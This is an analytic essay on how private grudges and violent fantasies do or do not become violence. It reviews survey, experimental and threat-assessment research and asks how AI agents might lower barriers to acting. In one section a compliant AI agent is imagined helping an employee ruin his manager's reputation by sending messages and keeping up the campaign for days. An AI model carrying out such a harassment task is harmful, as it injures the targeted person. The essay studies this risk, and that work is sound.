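# Private grudges, violent fantasies and AI agents: what keeps people from acting, and what could change

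## What separates a grudge from an act of violence?

A grudge is a lasting resentment of a particular person or group over a perceived wrong. Many people hold one at some time, and a good number of them imagine hurting the person they resent, but very few do it. Criminologists, psychologists and police officers have studied how those few move from resentment to violence, and suicide researchers have developed a detailed account of how a thought of harm does or does not become an act. People can now hand tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or code. These agents could matter a good deal if people hold back partly because harm takes time, skill and effort, all of which an agent can supply, but they matter much less if people hold back mainly because they do not want to do harm.

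### From thought to attempt

An employee's manager mocks his work in front of the whole team and a month later passes him over for promotion. The employee goes home and imagines hitting him. This is violent ideation, which *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) defines as thoughts, daydreams or fantasies of killing, seriously injuring or humiliating another person. A fantasy can meet this definition even if the person doesn't intend to act on it. Some people imagine unprovoked attacks, but violent fantasies are more typically a response to a threat or humiliation, as his is.

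A man who wishes his manager harm goes further than one who only thinks about it, because he would be glad if it happened. He forms an intention when he commits himself to causing the harm, and a plan when he decides how, when and where. In preparation, he gets what he needs or puts himself in a position to carry out the plan. This is often the first stage that leaves a trace another person could notice. An attempt is the act itself, whether or not it succeeds.

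Far fewer people report planning, preparing for or attempting murder than report thinking about it. In *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,726 Chinese students aged 12 to 18. For the previous six months, 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% reported plans, 1.3% reported preparation and 0.6% reported attempts.

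Professionals who assess threats use a similar set of stages, the "pathway to violence", but they define the stages differently. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* starts the pathway at ideation, which includes expressed thoughts and fantasies, and adds that many people have fleeting ones. *Understanding Hunters*, a text on people who stalk and attack a chosen target, puts grievance first and reserves "ideation" for people who have decided that violence is justified and necessary. The employee's daydream is ideation by the toolkit's definition but not by the stricter one. Any claim about what share of people "with ideation" go on to attack therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

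The stages also overlap. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* reports on people who had thought of suicide but never acted on it. Among those who denied ever having made a plan, 29% had taken preparatory actions. ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, a note for security staff, says of violence against others that people do not necessarily follow the pathway in order and can move along it quickly.

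### Intending and doing

Suppose the employee forms a real intention. Psychologists have studied what happens next extensively, mostly in people who meant to exercise, eat better or take their medicine. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions. The intention-action gap is the difference between how many people intend to do something and how many do it.

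Intention correlates fairly strongly with later behaviour, at 0.53 across 422 studies. But when researchers raise people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount in experiments, behaviour changes by only a small-to-medium amount, about a third of a standard deviation. Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they then did. Most of the gap between intention and behaviour came from people who intended to act and did not, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers".

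Some people don't act on their intentions for ordinary reasons. They forget, miss the moment, or have second thoughts when it arrives. Others never take the preliminary steps that the act depends on. Sheeran and Webb also report that people more often carry out an intention when doing so is easier, which depends on skill, resources, opportunity, other people's cooperation, and time and effort. Across 94 studies, people who planned in advance what they would do when a given situation arose reached their goals noticeably more often than people who only intended to reach them. This finding is relevant to AI because another person or a machine can supply a plan.

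Whether someone acts on an intention may also depend on whether it lasts. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite seven studies of physical activity in which intention correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when the intention stayed stable and at only 0.27 when it did not. An intention the employee forms in a rage on Monday may well be unstable. If so, anything that forces him to wait until Friday gives it time to lapse.

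The general mechanisms plausibly apply to violence too, since people forget, waver and fail to prepare whatever the goal. But the figure of one half does not carry over. Someone who skips the gym usually still wishes he had gone, whereas someone who does not attack his manager may be glad of it for the rest of his life. Most people with violent fantasies are also not inclined abstainers, because they never intended to act. Making an act easier helps a person who already means to do it. Whether it can also turn a wish into an intention is a separate and more worrying question.

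### Why people think of harm and why they act on it

Suicide researchers faced a similar problem. They knew a lot about who thinks of suicide but were still poor at predicting who would attempt it. They responded with the ideation-to-action framework. *Psychosocial factors that distinguish between men and women who have suicidal thoughts* (Richardson, Robb and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as the view that the development of suicidal thoughts and the move from thoughts to an attempt are separate processes, which researchers should explain separately.

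*The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour* (O'Connor and Kirtley, 2018) describes how a person feels defeated or humiliated, then trapped, and how feeling trapped leads to thoughts of suicide. Different factors govern whether the person acts on those thoughts, including access to means, exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour, fearlessness about death, tolerance of pain, planning, impulsivity, vivid mental images of the act, and past attempts. O'Connor and Kirtley concede that thought and intent blur together, and their model has no separate step between the two.

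O'Connor and Kirtley describe a study that compared college students who had attempted suicide with those who had only considered it. The two groups did not differ on the factors behind suicidal thoughts, once the researchers adjusted for the other factors, but they did differ on the factors behind acting. Parhi, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *When Losses Matter More*, restate the practical implication: depression and hopelessness are strongly associated with suicidal thoughts, but often do little to distinguish people who attempt suicide from people who only think about it.

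Chan, Wodchis and colleagues (2025) propose a single continuum from suicidal thoughts to action, rather than two separate sets of causes. In *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone*, they analysed survey answers from 14,708 people in Ontario and concluded that the same factors are associated with both suicidal thoughts and, among people who have them, plans or attempts. There are reasons for caution. Only 76 people had a plan or an attempt, and the analysis pools the two. The reported margins of error are far too narrow for so small a group, probably because the survey weights made the sample look larger than it was. Most importantly, the study compared factors such as age, income, marriage and mental disorder, but left out access to means and exposure to other people's attempts, which are the factors O'Connor and Kirtley expect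 to distinguish people who act from those who only think about suicide.

The research on suicide partly applies to violence against others. Humiliation can come before both, and some of the same people are at risk of both. *Suicide by Proxy*, a 2026 paper of forensic case reports, cites earlier research that links violent behaviour with completed suicide. The distinction between motive and action also applies, since whatever makes the employee hate his manager need not be what makes him able or willing to attack.

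The survey by Su and colleagues allows a rough check of whether thinking about murder and acting on it have different causes, and the results are mixed. Students with three or more friends were less likely than others to have thought about murder but about twice as likely to have prepared for it, as one would expect if the causes differ. But physically bullying others was associated with 2.4 times the odds of murderous thoughts and nearly 13 times the odds of an attempt, which fits a single cause that matters more for acting than for thinking. Both results are weak evidence, because only about 34 students reported attempts and the finding on friends was barely statistically significant.

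The parallel with suicide is weak in other places. A manager can run, fight back or call for help, while a suicidal person faces no such opponent. Fear of prison has no real counterpart in suicide, and the restraint someone must overcome to hurt another person is different from the fear of pain or death. Perhaps most important here, a person with a grudge can delegate the act to someone else. Researchers on violence also have much less evidence of this kind. Even for extremism, where the question is an obvious one, *Bridging the gap between radical beliefs and violent behavior* (2025) notes that few studies have explicitly tested whether strong ideological commitment is a precondition for violence. It is therefore sensible to borrow the distinction from suicide research but not its numbers.

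### Four kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything that stops a person at some point between thought and deed. The employee faces four kinds.

Inner restraint is anything within him that holds him back, such as pity, conscience, disgust, his view of himself as a decent man, or the fading of his anger. It can work at any stage, and for most people it presumably works so early that they never form an intention.

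Other people can stop a man with a grudge from acting on it. A friend might talk him down, his sister might notice that he speaks of nothing else, or someone whose help he needs might refuse. They can only do this if they know something about the grudge or his plans, so the stages when he talks, asks for help or visibly prepares are important.

The practical obstacles to violence are friction, meaning the time, effort, skill and money the act requires, and the difficulty of getting the means to carry it out. People face these obstacles mostly during planning and preparation, so someone who only daydreams about violence never encounters them.

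A person's fear of being caught includes fear of arrest, prison, and losing their job and reputation. It depends on how great they believe the risk is, which may differ from the actual risk.

One event often triggers several of these restraints at once. If someone with a grudge has to ask an acquaintance for help, he faces a practical obstacle, gives the acquaintance a chance to refuse, creates a witness, and hears himself say his plan aloud.

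### What a machine could take over

Suppose the employee decides to ruin the manager's reputation and asks an AI system for help. AI companies train their systems to decline many such requests, but we will assume for now that this system complies.

A search engine gives a man with a grudge a list of pages. He must read and judge them, work out what to do, write every word and carry it all out himself. A chatbot, an AI system that answers in conversation, can do much of the reading and nearly all of the writing, and can turn a vague wish into an ordered plan, but it leaves any action to him. An agent can also send the messages, fill in the forms, check for replies and carry on the next day.

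| What the grudge requires | Search engine | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting it and giving the order | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Sorting information, writing, planning | Employee | Mostly the machine | Mostly the machine |
| Carrying out steps online | Employee | Employee | Machine |
| Keeping at it for days | Employee | Employee | Machine |
| Anything that takes a body | Employee | Employee | Employee, or someone else he enlists |

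Besides changing the amount of work, an agent may give a person with a grudge fewer chances to reconsider. He has to press "send" for every message to a chatbot, and could change his mind each time, but he may need to decide only once with an agent.

Companies already sell agents of this kind to the public. These agents can browse websites, write and run code, and work through multi-step tasks with little supervision, though they still make mistakes and fail at some requests.

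### Impulsive and planned violence

The employee might instead have punched his manager in the meeting. He would have gone from thought to wish to act in a few seconds, without planning, preparing or consulting an AI agent. Practical obstacles would hardly have mattered, except for whether a weapon was within reach. Impulsive violence like this skips most of the stages. Because planned violence passes through most of them, every kind of barrier has a chance to prevent it, and there are tasks the person could give an AI agent.

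Threat assessors use the term targeted violence for violence that is premeditated and serves a particular objective. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* that threat assessment applies only to this kind of violence, since an assessor can do nothing about a person who gives no sign beforehand. Mass shootings are one example. According to an FBI pamphlet, active shooters do not "just snap" but consider, plan and prepare, and half of those studied had an identifiable grievance over a personal or workplace setback. Everyone studied had attacked, so the figure cannot show how many people with the same grievance never do.

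Almond and colleagues compared people who acted with people who did not. They recruited 257 adults online, nearly all in the United States, who said they had threatened someone with violence, and excluded anyone who had made the threat in the same situation as the violence. Of the 133 who later committed or attempted a violent act, 91 reported research, planning or preparation, compared with 23 of the other 124. The difference is large, but the definition of violence was broad enough to include a shove, and the study relied on people's own memories of what they did. About half the sample committed or attempted violence, far more than one would find among people with grudges in general.

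There were exceptions to this rule in both directions. Forty-two people became violent but reported no research, planning or preparation, even though the study had excluded the most sudden cases. Another 23 made a threat and began to research, plan or prepare, but said they committed no violence.

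## How common are fantasies of killing and revenge, and how often are they acted on?

About two-thirds of the American undergraduates in the best-known surveys said they had imagined killing someone. The psychologists Kenrick and Sheets, who published the surveys in 1993, asked students in the first whether they had ever had a homicidal fantasy, and 73% of men and 66% of women said yes. In the second, they asked how often students had such fantasies about several kinds of people, and 79% of men and 58% of women reported at least one. *The Relationship Between a Predisposition to Think About Killing and Media Violence* (Boyson, 2006) gives the overall rates as 68% and 69%, so changing the question made little difference to the overall result.

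Crabb (2000), in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, gave undergraduates the narrower task of describing a recent incident in which they had thought about killing someone. According to Boyson, 45% of 295 participants recalled one.

The highest figures come from David Buss, an evolutionary psychologist, who reported in a popular book that 91% of men and 84% of women had had at least one vivid fantasy of killing someone. He first surveyed a class of students, then extended the research to several countries. An excerpt on the bookseller Powell's website puts the sample at more than 4,000 people, while the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* puts it at 5,000, including 375 murderers. The murderers do not explain the high rate, because even if all of them were men with such fantasies and half the sample was male, excluding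 them would lower the men's figure by only about two points. But the university's release does not describe how Buss found the other participants, and people who agree to long interviews about murder may not be typical, so Kenrick and Sheets's two-thirds is a safer figure for students.

For the z-proso study, researchers in Zurich have followed one group of children since they started primary school in 2004. They asked participants whether, in the past 30 days, they had imagined killing someone they knew. At age 17, about 25% of boys and 13% of girls had done so at least once, according to the University of Cambridge, whose criminologist Manuel Eisner led the analysis. By age 20, the figures had fallen to 14% and 5.5%.

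In their 2025 paper on the same group, Eisner and colleagues used average scores on a 12-item scale that also covers injuring and humiliating people. Scores fell for both sexes between ages 17 and 20, then kept falling for men up to 24 but levelled off for women. The gap between the sexes shrank from about half a standard deviation to about a quarter. People who scored high at one age also tended to score high at the next, with a coefficient of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that nobody changed rank. People therefore seem to partly grow out of violent fantasies, though some remain more prone to them than others.

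The same scale gave similar results in Lebanon. Fekih-Romdhane, Malaeb and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, gave it to 577 adolescents aged 13 to 18, who passed the online survey on to one another. About 29% had thought at least rarely about killing someone they knew, and 3% did so often or very often. Boys and girls scored about the same, unlike in Zurich.

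Thoughts of revenge are more common than thoughts of killing. In the Lebanese sample, 44% had thought at least rarely about using violence to get back at someone who had harmed them. Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues also cite earlier Swiss research in which 36% of young people had thought about violent revenge and 37% about humiliating someone they despised. *Fantasies of Revenge*, discussed below, does not provide a comparable rate because the researchers asked every participant to recall a revenge fantasy.

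### Serious thoughts among adults

Until recently, researchers knew much less about adults than about students and teenagers, who are easy to survey. Between May and September 2025, Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen of the University of Michigan surveyed 7,034 American adults and weighted the answers to match the national population. They asked whether people had "seriously thought about shooting another person", as quoted in FOX 13 News' *About 19 million people in the US have thought about shooting someone*. An estimated 7.3% of adults had seriously thought about it at some time in their lives, and 3.3% in the past year. The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people, but study suggests options* puts these shares at 19.4 million and about 8.7 million people.

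Gun owners were no more likely than other people to have had such thoughts. This fits the suicide researchers' view that access to means affects whether people act more than whether they think about acting.

Of the people who had seriously thought about shooting someone, about 8% had taken a gun to a particular place to shoot, or possibly shoot, someone, and about 21% had considered getting a gun for the purpose. The university describes the 21% as a share of people who did not own guns, but *Millions of adults in the US have seriously considered shooting someone* (Petrova, 2026) describes it as a share of everyone with such thoughts and equates it with 4.1 million people. Petrova's version is probably right, since 4.1 million is 21% of 19.4 million, the total number of people with such thoughts.

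Similarly, surveys on political violence find that more people approve of violence than are willing to commit it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026) analysed answers that 8,620 American adults gave in 2022. The share who thought violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 17 political objectives ranged from about a quarter to a half, depending on people's party and how strongly they identified with it. Fewer than 3% were themselves very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political ends. Fewer than 2% thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone, even if they considered political violence justified in that situation.

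### Why the figures run from 3% to 91%

The time window accounts for some of the spread. Surprisingly, though, nearly half of the adults in Hicks and Ilgen's survey who had ever seriously thought about shooting someone had such thoughts in the past year. If people had these thoughts only once, at a random point in their lives, that share would be much smaller. Either the same people have them repeatedly, which would fit the stability that Eisner and colleagues found, or people forget the older ones, which would make every lifetime figure too low.

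The wording probably matters more. Someone who pictured strangling a flatmate during an argument over the washing-up would answer yes to Kenrick and Sheets's question but no to Hicks and Ilgen's, because the thought was not serious and did not involve a gun. In Crabb's study, firearms featured in 23% of the fantasies. If the same share applied to the 45% of students with a recent fantasy, about 10% would have recently imagined killing someone with a gun. This is still three times the past-year figure for American adults, but much closer to it than 45% is.

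Age explains part of what remains. In Zurich, the rate of murderous thoughts fell by more than 40% in three years, and Hicks and Ilgen also found that younger adults reported thoughts of shooting someone more often than older adults did. Surveys of undergraduates therefore sample people near the age when such thoughts are most frequent, so two-thirds is not a reliable estimate for the general population.

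Boyson summarises four studies in which between a third and a half of psychiatric patients reported thoughts of killing others. That is lower than the rate among Kenrick and Sheets's healthy students. The difference is more likely to come from the questions asked than from students being more murderous. Clinicians ask about thoughts that trouble a patient now, whereas Kenrick and Sheets asked about any fantasy ever. The rate in emergency departments is lower still. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male* (Patel, Rehmani and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of a national American sample that put homicidal ideation there at 0.25%.

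People may also answer dishonestly. Adults have reason to deny having thought about shooting someone, even in an online survey, while some teenagers enjoy giving shocking answers. Hicks and Ilgen acknowledge that their results depend on honest answers and on who chose to take part. Nobody knows how large these errors are, but they probably lower the adult figures and may raise some of the teenage ones.

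Most young adults have at some point pictured killing someone, but the group who might take up an easier way of doing harm is smaller. The best available estimate for serious thoughts of killing someone by shooting is 3.3% a year. This figure is an incomplete measure of that group because it leaves out other methods of killing and revenge that stops short of killing.

### Whom people imagine killing, and what provokes them

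Hicks and Ilgen let people name more than one target. Just over half of those who had thought about shooting someone named an enemy, and a quarter named a stranger, such as one they had clashed with. About 14% named a government official or employee, 10% a family member, 10% a former partner and 9% a current partner. Most of these are kinds of people someone can have a history with, as the employee in the previous section has with his manager.

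Men in Kenrick and Sheets's surveys were more likely than women to imagine killing strangers and co-workers. Women's most recent fantasies concerned relatives more often than men's did, apparently because men had more fantasies about everyone else rather than fewer about their families. The surveys also gave some sign that step-parents featured more than expected, given how long students had lived with them.

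These fantasies are usually triggered by something another person has done. Students most often told Kenrick and Sheets that they had felt personally threatened, and most of the fantasies Crabb collected followed a frustrating or threatening encounter. The provocation can be small or serious. Boyson describes a young man who imagined killing a stranger who kept flicking his hat at a basketball game. Another student imagined killing the drunk driver who had caused her best friend's death. Only a minority of the fantasies were unprovoked. In one of these, a student wondered what it would be like to kill for a living as a gangster.

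In Buss's research, 54% of men who had thought about killing a partner said the thought came after she ended the relationship. Women's fantasies most often followed repeated physical, sexual or psychological abuse.

The Zurich researchers measured provocation in the most detail. They asked about 23 kinds of mistreatment over the previous year, from taunts and beatings to sexual harassment and violent parenting, and about violent fantasies of any sort over the previous month. The probability of a violent fantasy was 56% among 17-year-old boys who reported no mistreatment, 85% among those who reported five kinds and 97% among those who reported ten. For girls the figures were 23%, 59% and 73%. Misfortunes without a culprit, such as money troubles or parents separating, made no significant difference. According to the University of Cambridge, Eisner's explanation is that hardship in general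 may anger or upset people, but harm from another person makes them want revenge.

These are associations, so mistreatment may not be the whole cause. Boys who get into many fights will report more beatings and may also think more about violence. But the contrast with other misfortunes is hard to explain unless being wronged by somebody matters in itself.

People also imagine different kinds of revenge. In *Fantasies of Revenge* (2023), men were twice as likely as women to describe an open, direct act. Vengeful people, and people who felt strongly entitled to special treatment, had more frequent and more intense revenge fantasies, but were no more likely to imagine direct revenge than the indirect or hidden kind. Covert revenge would be the easiest kind to carry out online, and researchers have studied it much less than violence.

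### How many get from thought to attempt

Su and colleagues were the only researchers to survey the same people about every stage. In late 2013, they gave Chinese pupils a questionnaire with one yes-or-no question for each stage.

| Reported for the past six months | All pupils | Boys | Girls | Drop from previous stage, all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of murder | 9.9% | 12.2% | 7.7% | – |
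| Plans | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Preparation | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 54% |
| Attempts | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 54% |

There were about six attempts for every hundred pupils who had thought about murder. The largest drop comes at the first step, where nearly three-quarters of these pupils reported no plan. Those without a plan had not yet faced the practical difficulties of killing anyone, so effort or lack of means probably didn't stop most of them, although some may have dismissed the idea because it looked too hard. The later drops are also large, and practical help with a killing could make a difference at those stages.

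The gap between boys and girls widens from thoughts to attempts. Boys were about one and a half times as likely as girls to report murderous thoughts, but their odds of reporting an attempt were about seven times as high. This implies that roughly 8% of the boys and 2% of the girls who had thought about murder reported an attempt. The figure for girls is based on about four people, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the widening gap suggests that thinking about murder and attempting it have partly different causes.

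Su and colleagues asked pupils about all four stages at once and did not follow them over time, so these percentages don't show how likely a person is to move from one stage to the next. A pupil who began thinking about murder a week before the survey, for example, would have had little time to plan one. We also can't assume that everyone who reported preparation reported a plan, because people in suicide research often report one without the other.

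Hicks and Ilgen's survey of American adults is a rough check on the Chinese figure. In the Chinese survey, there were 13 reports of preparation for every hundred pupils with murderous thoughts. Among the American adults who had seriously thought about shooting someone, 8% had taken a gun somewhere with that in mind. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the surveys differ in country, age, time window and method. In both, however, a small but not negligible minority took a physical step.

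### Why 0.6% is not a homicide rate

If 0.6% of pupils attempted murder in six months, that is 600 in every 100,000, or 1,200 a year at the same rate. Patel and colleagues cite a worldwide murder rate of 6.1 per 100,000 people for 2022, so the reported attempts are about 200 times as frequent as actual murders. Su and colleagues' own paper gives US homicide rates for 2010 of 4.8 per 100,000 people overall and 11.7 per 100,000 among those aged 15 to 24. The rate of reported attempts is still about 100 times the higher of these. None of these murder rates is for Chinese schoolchildren, but no plausible rate for them would close a gap this large.

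Much of the difference probably arises because many pupils who reported an attempt meant something milder than trying to kill someone. A boy who punched a classmate while wishing him dead could truthfully tick "yes" to an attempt. Some of the difference arises because most murder attempts fail, but probably not much of it, since a hundred serious attempts for every death would put far more teenagers in hospitals and courts than there are.

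Careless and joking answers are another problem, and they distort an estimate most when the true number is small. If one pupil in 200 had ticked "yes" as a joke, that alone would have produced 29 of the 34 or so reported attempts. Fewer than 1% of pupils said they had bullied others in all four of the ways the researchers asked about, yet this group accounts for eight or nine of the reported attempts. These pupils may be exceptionally violent, or they may have ticked "yes" to everything.

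The same problem affects the figures for preparation and planning less, because more pupils reported them, and hardly affects the figures for thoughts. The first drop in the table is therefore the most reliable, and the last is the least reliable.

Official statistics allow a different estimate of how rarely people act on these fantasies. At the American rate of 2010, there would be about 290 homicides for every 100,000 people over sixty years of adult life. If each had a different killer, about one person in 350 would kill someone in a lifetime. If two-thirds of people imagine killing someone, as the students did, fewer than one in 200 of them ever do it. The estimate is crude, and the true share is probably lower, because some people kill more than once and some killers never had a fantasy beforehand. Rates have also changed since 2010. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*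 (Gramlich, 2026) reports that American gun deaths, which include suicides, fell for a third year running in 2024 but remained among the highest annual totals on record. Changes of that kind would not alter the estimate much.

People who seriously think about shooting someone are more likely to act, though the odds are still low. American hospitals recorded over 116,000 emergency visits for gun assaults in 2023, as Petrova notes. Suppose each visit had a different attacker, and every attacker had seriously thought in the preceding year about shooting someone. The attackers would then make up about 1.3% of the 8.7 million people who have such thoughts in a year. The number of people who fire at someone could be higher, because hospital visits don't include victims who die at the scene or shots that miss. But it would have to be nearly four times the number of visits to reach 5%.

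Hicks points out that a small share of a very large group is still a lot of people, which is how rare acts add up to tens of thousands of gun injuries a year. If something made acting easier, and an additional 1% of the 8.7 million shot someone, there would be 87,000 more attackers.

### Do violent thoughts predict violence?

People who think about violence a lot are more aggressive on average. In the Lebanese survey, scores for violent thoughts correlated at 0.59 with scores for physical aggression. That is a strong association by the standards of psychology, but each score accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other (0.59 squared).

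Even that overstates how well thoughts predict acts. The adolescents answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so anyone inclined to exaggerate would have raised both scores. The aggression measure had only three items, and one of them was about threatening people, not attacking them. The correlation is also between present thoughts and present aggression, so it doesn't show which came first.

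Boyson reports an earlier survey of undergraduates with the opposite result. Aggressive students were no more likely than others to have had homicidal thoughts, but students who scored high on empathy were more likely to. Boyson suspects this is because of how the survey measured both things. Asking people to list any murderous thought they can remember picks up momentary reactions to upsetting events, and the empathy scale partly measures how easily people become upset. Both surveys could be right if constant fantasies are more closely linked to aggression than occasional ones. Frequency and persistence would then be the features to look for, but this is a guess based on two studies that used different questions.

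There is less evidence on whether people who have violent fantasies later commit violence. Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues call it limited and say it applies especially to people with mental disorders. For the second point, they cite the study that introduced the Schedule of Imagined Violence, a set of eight questions, the first of which is whether a person ever has daydreams or thoughts of physically hurting others. Eisner and colleagues add that in studies of the general population, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders, people who mentally rehearsed aggressive scenes were more violent later. The HCR-20, a guide clinicians widely use to judge the risk of violence, includes an item on violent thoughts, plans and urges.

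Such studies can't easily show that the thoughts themselves contribute to violence. Among boys in Zurich, a combined measure of aggressiveness between the ages of 7 and 11, as reported by teachers and the children themselves, had an association of 0.49 with violent thoughts at 17 to 24. For girls the association was 0.27. An aggressive boy may therefore grow into a young man who both fantasises about violence and commits it, without the fantasies causing the violence. The earlier Zurich study of mistreatment did not examine whether the resulting fantasies led to violence.

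Researchers also disagree about what the fantasies are for. Buss argues that the human mind has evolved adaptations for killing, and treats the fantasies as evidence of them. Eisner suggests more cautiously that the brain may be rehearsing future scenarios, so that people who have been attacked are prepared for the next time. Rehearsal need not lead to violence, since someone who imagines a fight in detail may also imagine losing it or going to prison. Fantasies are common and killings are rare, which counts against any strong version of the idea that fantasizing naturally leads to killing, but doesn't show which weaker version is right.

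A screening test based on violent thoughts can catch most violent people and still be of little use if it also flags most other people. The Swiss team that developed the 12-item scale found that a cut-off score of 15.5 correctly identified over 70% of young people who had already committed robbery, extortion or assault or carried a weapon. Under the scoring used by Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues, a person who answers "never" to every question gets 12 points, and the average Lebanese adolescent got about 19. If the Swiss team scored answers in the same way, the average Lebanese teenager would count as a risk. Flagging so many people would be a serious problem for companies trying to decide which users to report.

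*Prospective Prediction of Juvenile Homicide/Attempted Homicide among Early-Onset Juvenile Offenders* reports that studies that try to predict a first homicide in advance are "virtually non-existent". It studied young people who had already been through the courts for offences that began early in life. Being male predicted homicide or attempted homicide by the age of 18. Violence at home, criminal parents, poor school results and the young person's own criminal record did not, although earlier studies that looked back at the lives of known killers had found that they mattered. The researchers suspect the findings differ because early offenders tend to have such backgrounds whether or not they go on to kill.

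### Looking back from attackers

Studies of people who have already attacked often find grievances. Eisner and colleagues cite studies in which convicted murderers, terrorists, school shooters and serial killers were often persistently preoccupied with grievance, hatred and retaliation. The FBI found that about half of the active shooters it studied had a grievance specifically over a personal or workplace setback. Because these studies start from people who attacked, they don't show how likely a person with a grievance is to attack.

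An invented example shows why this does not follow. In a city of a million adults, 300,000 hold a grudge. Twenty people carry out a planned attack in a given year, and 16 of them held a grudge. An investigator who studies the attackers will find that 80% held a grudge, but only about one in 19,000 people with a grudge attacked anybody. Although people with a grudge are about nine times as likely to attack as people without one, knowing who holds a grudge is almost no help in finding the attackers beforehand.

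Of the killers in Buss's research, 72% said they had had fantasies of killing before they did it. That figure alone does not show that such fantasies are a warning sign, because 91% of men in the same research had had one at some time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the killers were describing the period before the murder and the other men their whole lives. To learn whether 72% is high, one would need to ask men who had killed nobody about a period of the same length.

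Hindsight also affects what investigators find. After a mass shooting, police and journalists look for a motive by reading the attacker's diaries and messages and interviewing people who knew him. Nobody looks this closely at a resentful man who never attacks anyone, so his grievances go unrecorded.

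## Which feelings, habits and people hold someone back?

Researchers rarely study resentful people who never attack anyone, so most evidence on what restrains people comes from laboratory experiments, surveys and security camera footage. Some people are held back by feelings that arise when they are face to face with the person they want to hurt. Someone who does harm from a distance may never have those feelings, but self-control, moral rules or a friend's advice could still stop them.

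### Aversion to hurting someone

People who dislike hurting others may be upset by the victim's suffering, or by the act itself even when nobody suffers. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested the second possibility by asking people to carry out violent acts they knew were fake. The study split 108 adults into three groups. One group performed five acts, such as striking an experimenter's padded shin with a hammer, firing a replica gun at his face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do the same. The third group made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

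The researchers measured how strongly each person's blood vessels resisted blood flow by dividing average blood pressure by the heart's output and multiplying the result by 80. This resistance rises when the vessels tighten under stress.

| Average change in resistance from rest | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the fake violence | 75 | 47 |
| Watched the fake violence | 34 | 10 |
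| Performed harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

While people were still thinking about the first act, the average rise was already 90 among those about to perform it, compared with about 30 in each of the other groups. If people were reacting only to the thought of a suffering victim, those who watched should have reacted as strongly as those who acted. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the act itself as well as to its result.

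However, people who performed the violence and people who watched it reported feeling equally bad afterwards, so the two groups differed only in how their blood vessels responded. Individuals also varied a great deal, and the researchers had to discard the physiological readings of 33 participants, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible values. Most importantly, only one participant refused to perform any of the acts. More might have refused if the violence had been real, since they all knew that no harm would follow, but the experiment shows only that people felt discomfort, not that it held them back.

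A second experiment by the same team weakly linked these bodily reactions to moral judgement. People whose blood vessels tightened more during a stressful arithmetic task thought it less acceptable to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the other passengers. The correlation was −0.31 among 51 people, and it disappeared when they had to answer yes or no.

If people are averse to acts that look and feel violent, they may be less averse to harmful acts that do not. Cushman and colleagues give the examples of signing an order for torture and pressing a button that releases a bomb, but they did not test whether people are less averse to such acts. Plausibly, the employee with a grudge would feel sick at the thought of hitting his manager but feel very little while typing a false accusation against him.

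### Tension and fear in a confrontation

The sociologist Randall Collins thinks that people are bad at violence mainly because confrontation frightens them. *Two violent trajectories on the micro-macro continuum* (Collins, 2017) draws on photographs and videos of fights. People look angry while a quarrel builds up, but when they become violent their faces show tension and fear. Their hearts race, and at high levels of adrenaline they lose control of their bodies. Many fights therefore end in a stand-off, and in others people swing wildly and miss, or hit the wrong person. In most confrontations, a few of the people present commit nearly all the violence.

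Collins describes five ways around this barrier. Attackers most often pick someone weak or already intimidated. They may also fight as part of a coordinated group, perform for an audience, strike from a distance, or hide their intentions until the last moment. In The Conversation's interview *Face to face humans are not good at violence*, Collins ties the inhibition specifically to face-to-face contact with an opponent, so someone who attacks from a distance would not have to overcome it.

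Weenink, Tuma and van Bruchem (2022), in *How to Start a Fight*, looked for this tension in phone recordings of three street fights and could not find it. In one, a young man they call Ben tried to make an unwilling opponent, Tobi, keep fighting. Ben insulted him, counted down to an attack, slapped him and then punched him, and others in the group joined in kicking him. Ben did not appear to be struggling to overcome any fear.

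Weenink and colleagues acknowledge that three recordings are very few. They also chose fights in which one person attacked a victim who no longer posed a threat. Ben had a passive victim and a supportive audience, two of the conditions in which Collins would expect an attacker to overcome his tension, so the recording of him is weaker evidence against Collins than it first appears.

Collins's theory allows five ways around the barrier, though, so it can explain almost any completed attack after the fact. A better test would compare confrontations that turned violent with similar ones that did not, as Weenink and colleagues also recommend.

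### Soldiers who would not fire

Writers who believe in a natural resistance to killing often cite S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 20% of infantrymen had fired their weapons in battle during the Second World War, and attributed this to an inner resistance to killing. Cushman and colleagues cite a related claim that frontline soldiers often deliberately miss enemies they can see.

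Marshall's figure is probably worthless. The military historian Roger Spiller studied Marshall's papers and concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention" (quoted by the History News Network). The aide who accompanied Marshall in Europe did not remember hearing him ask soldiers whether they had fired.

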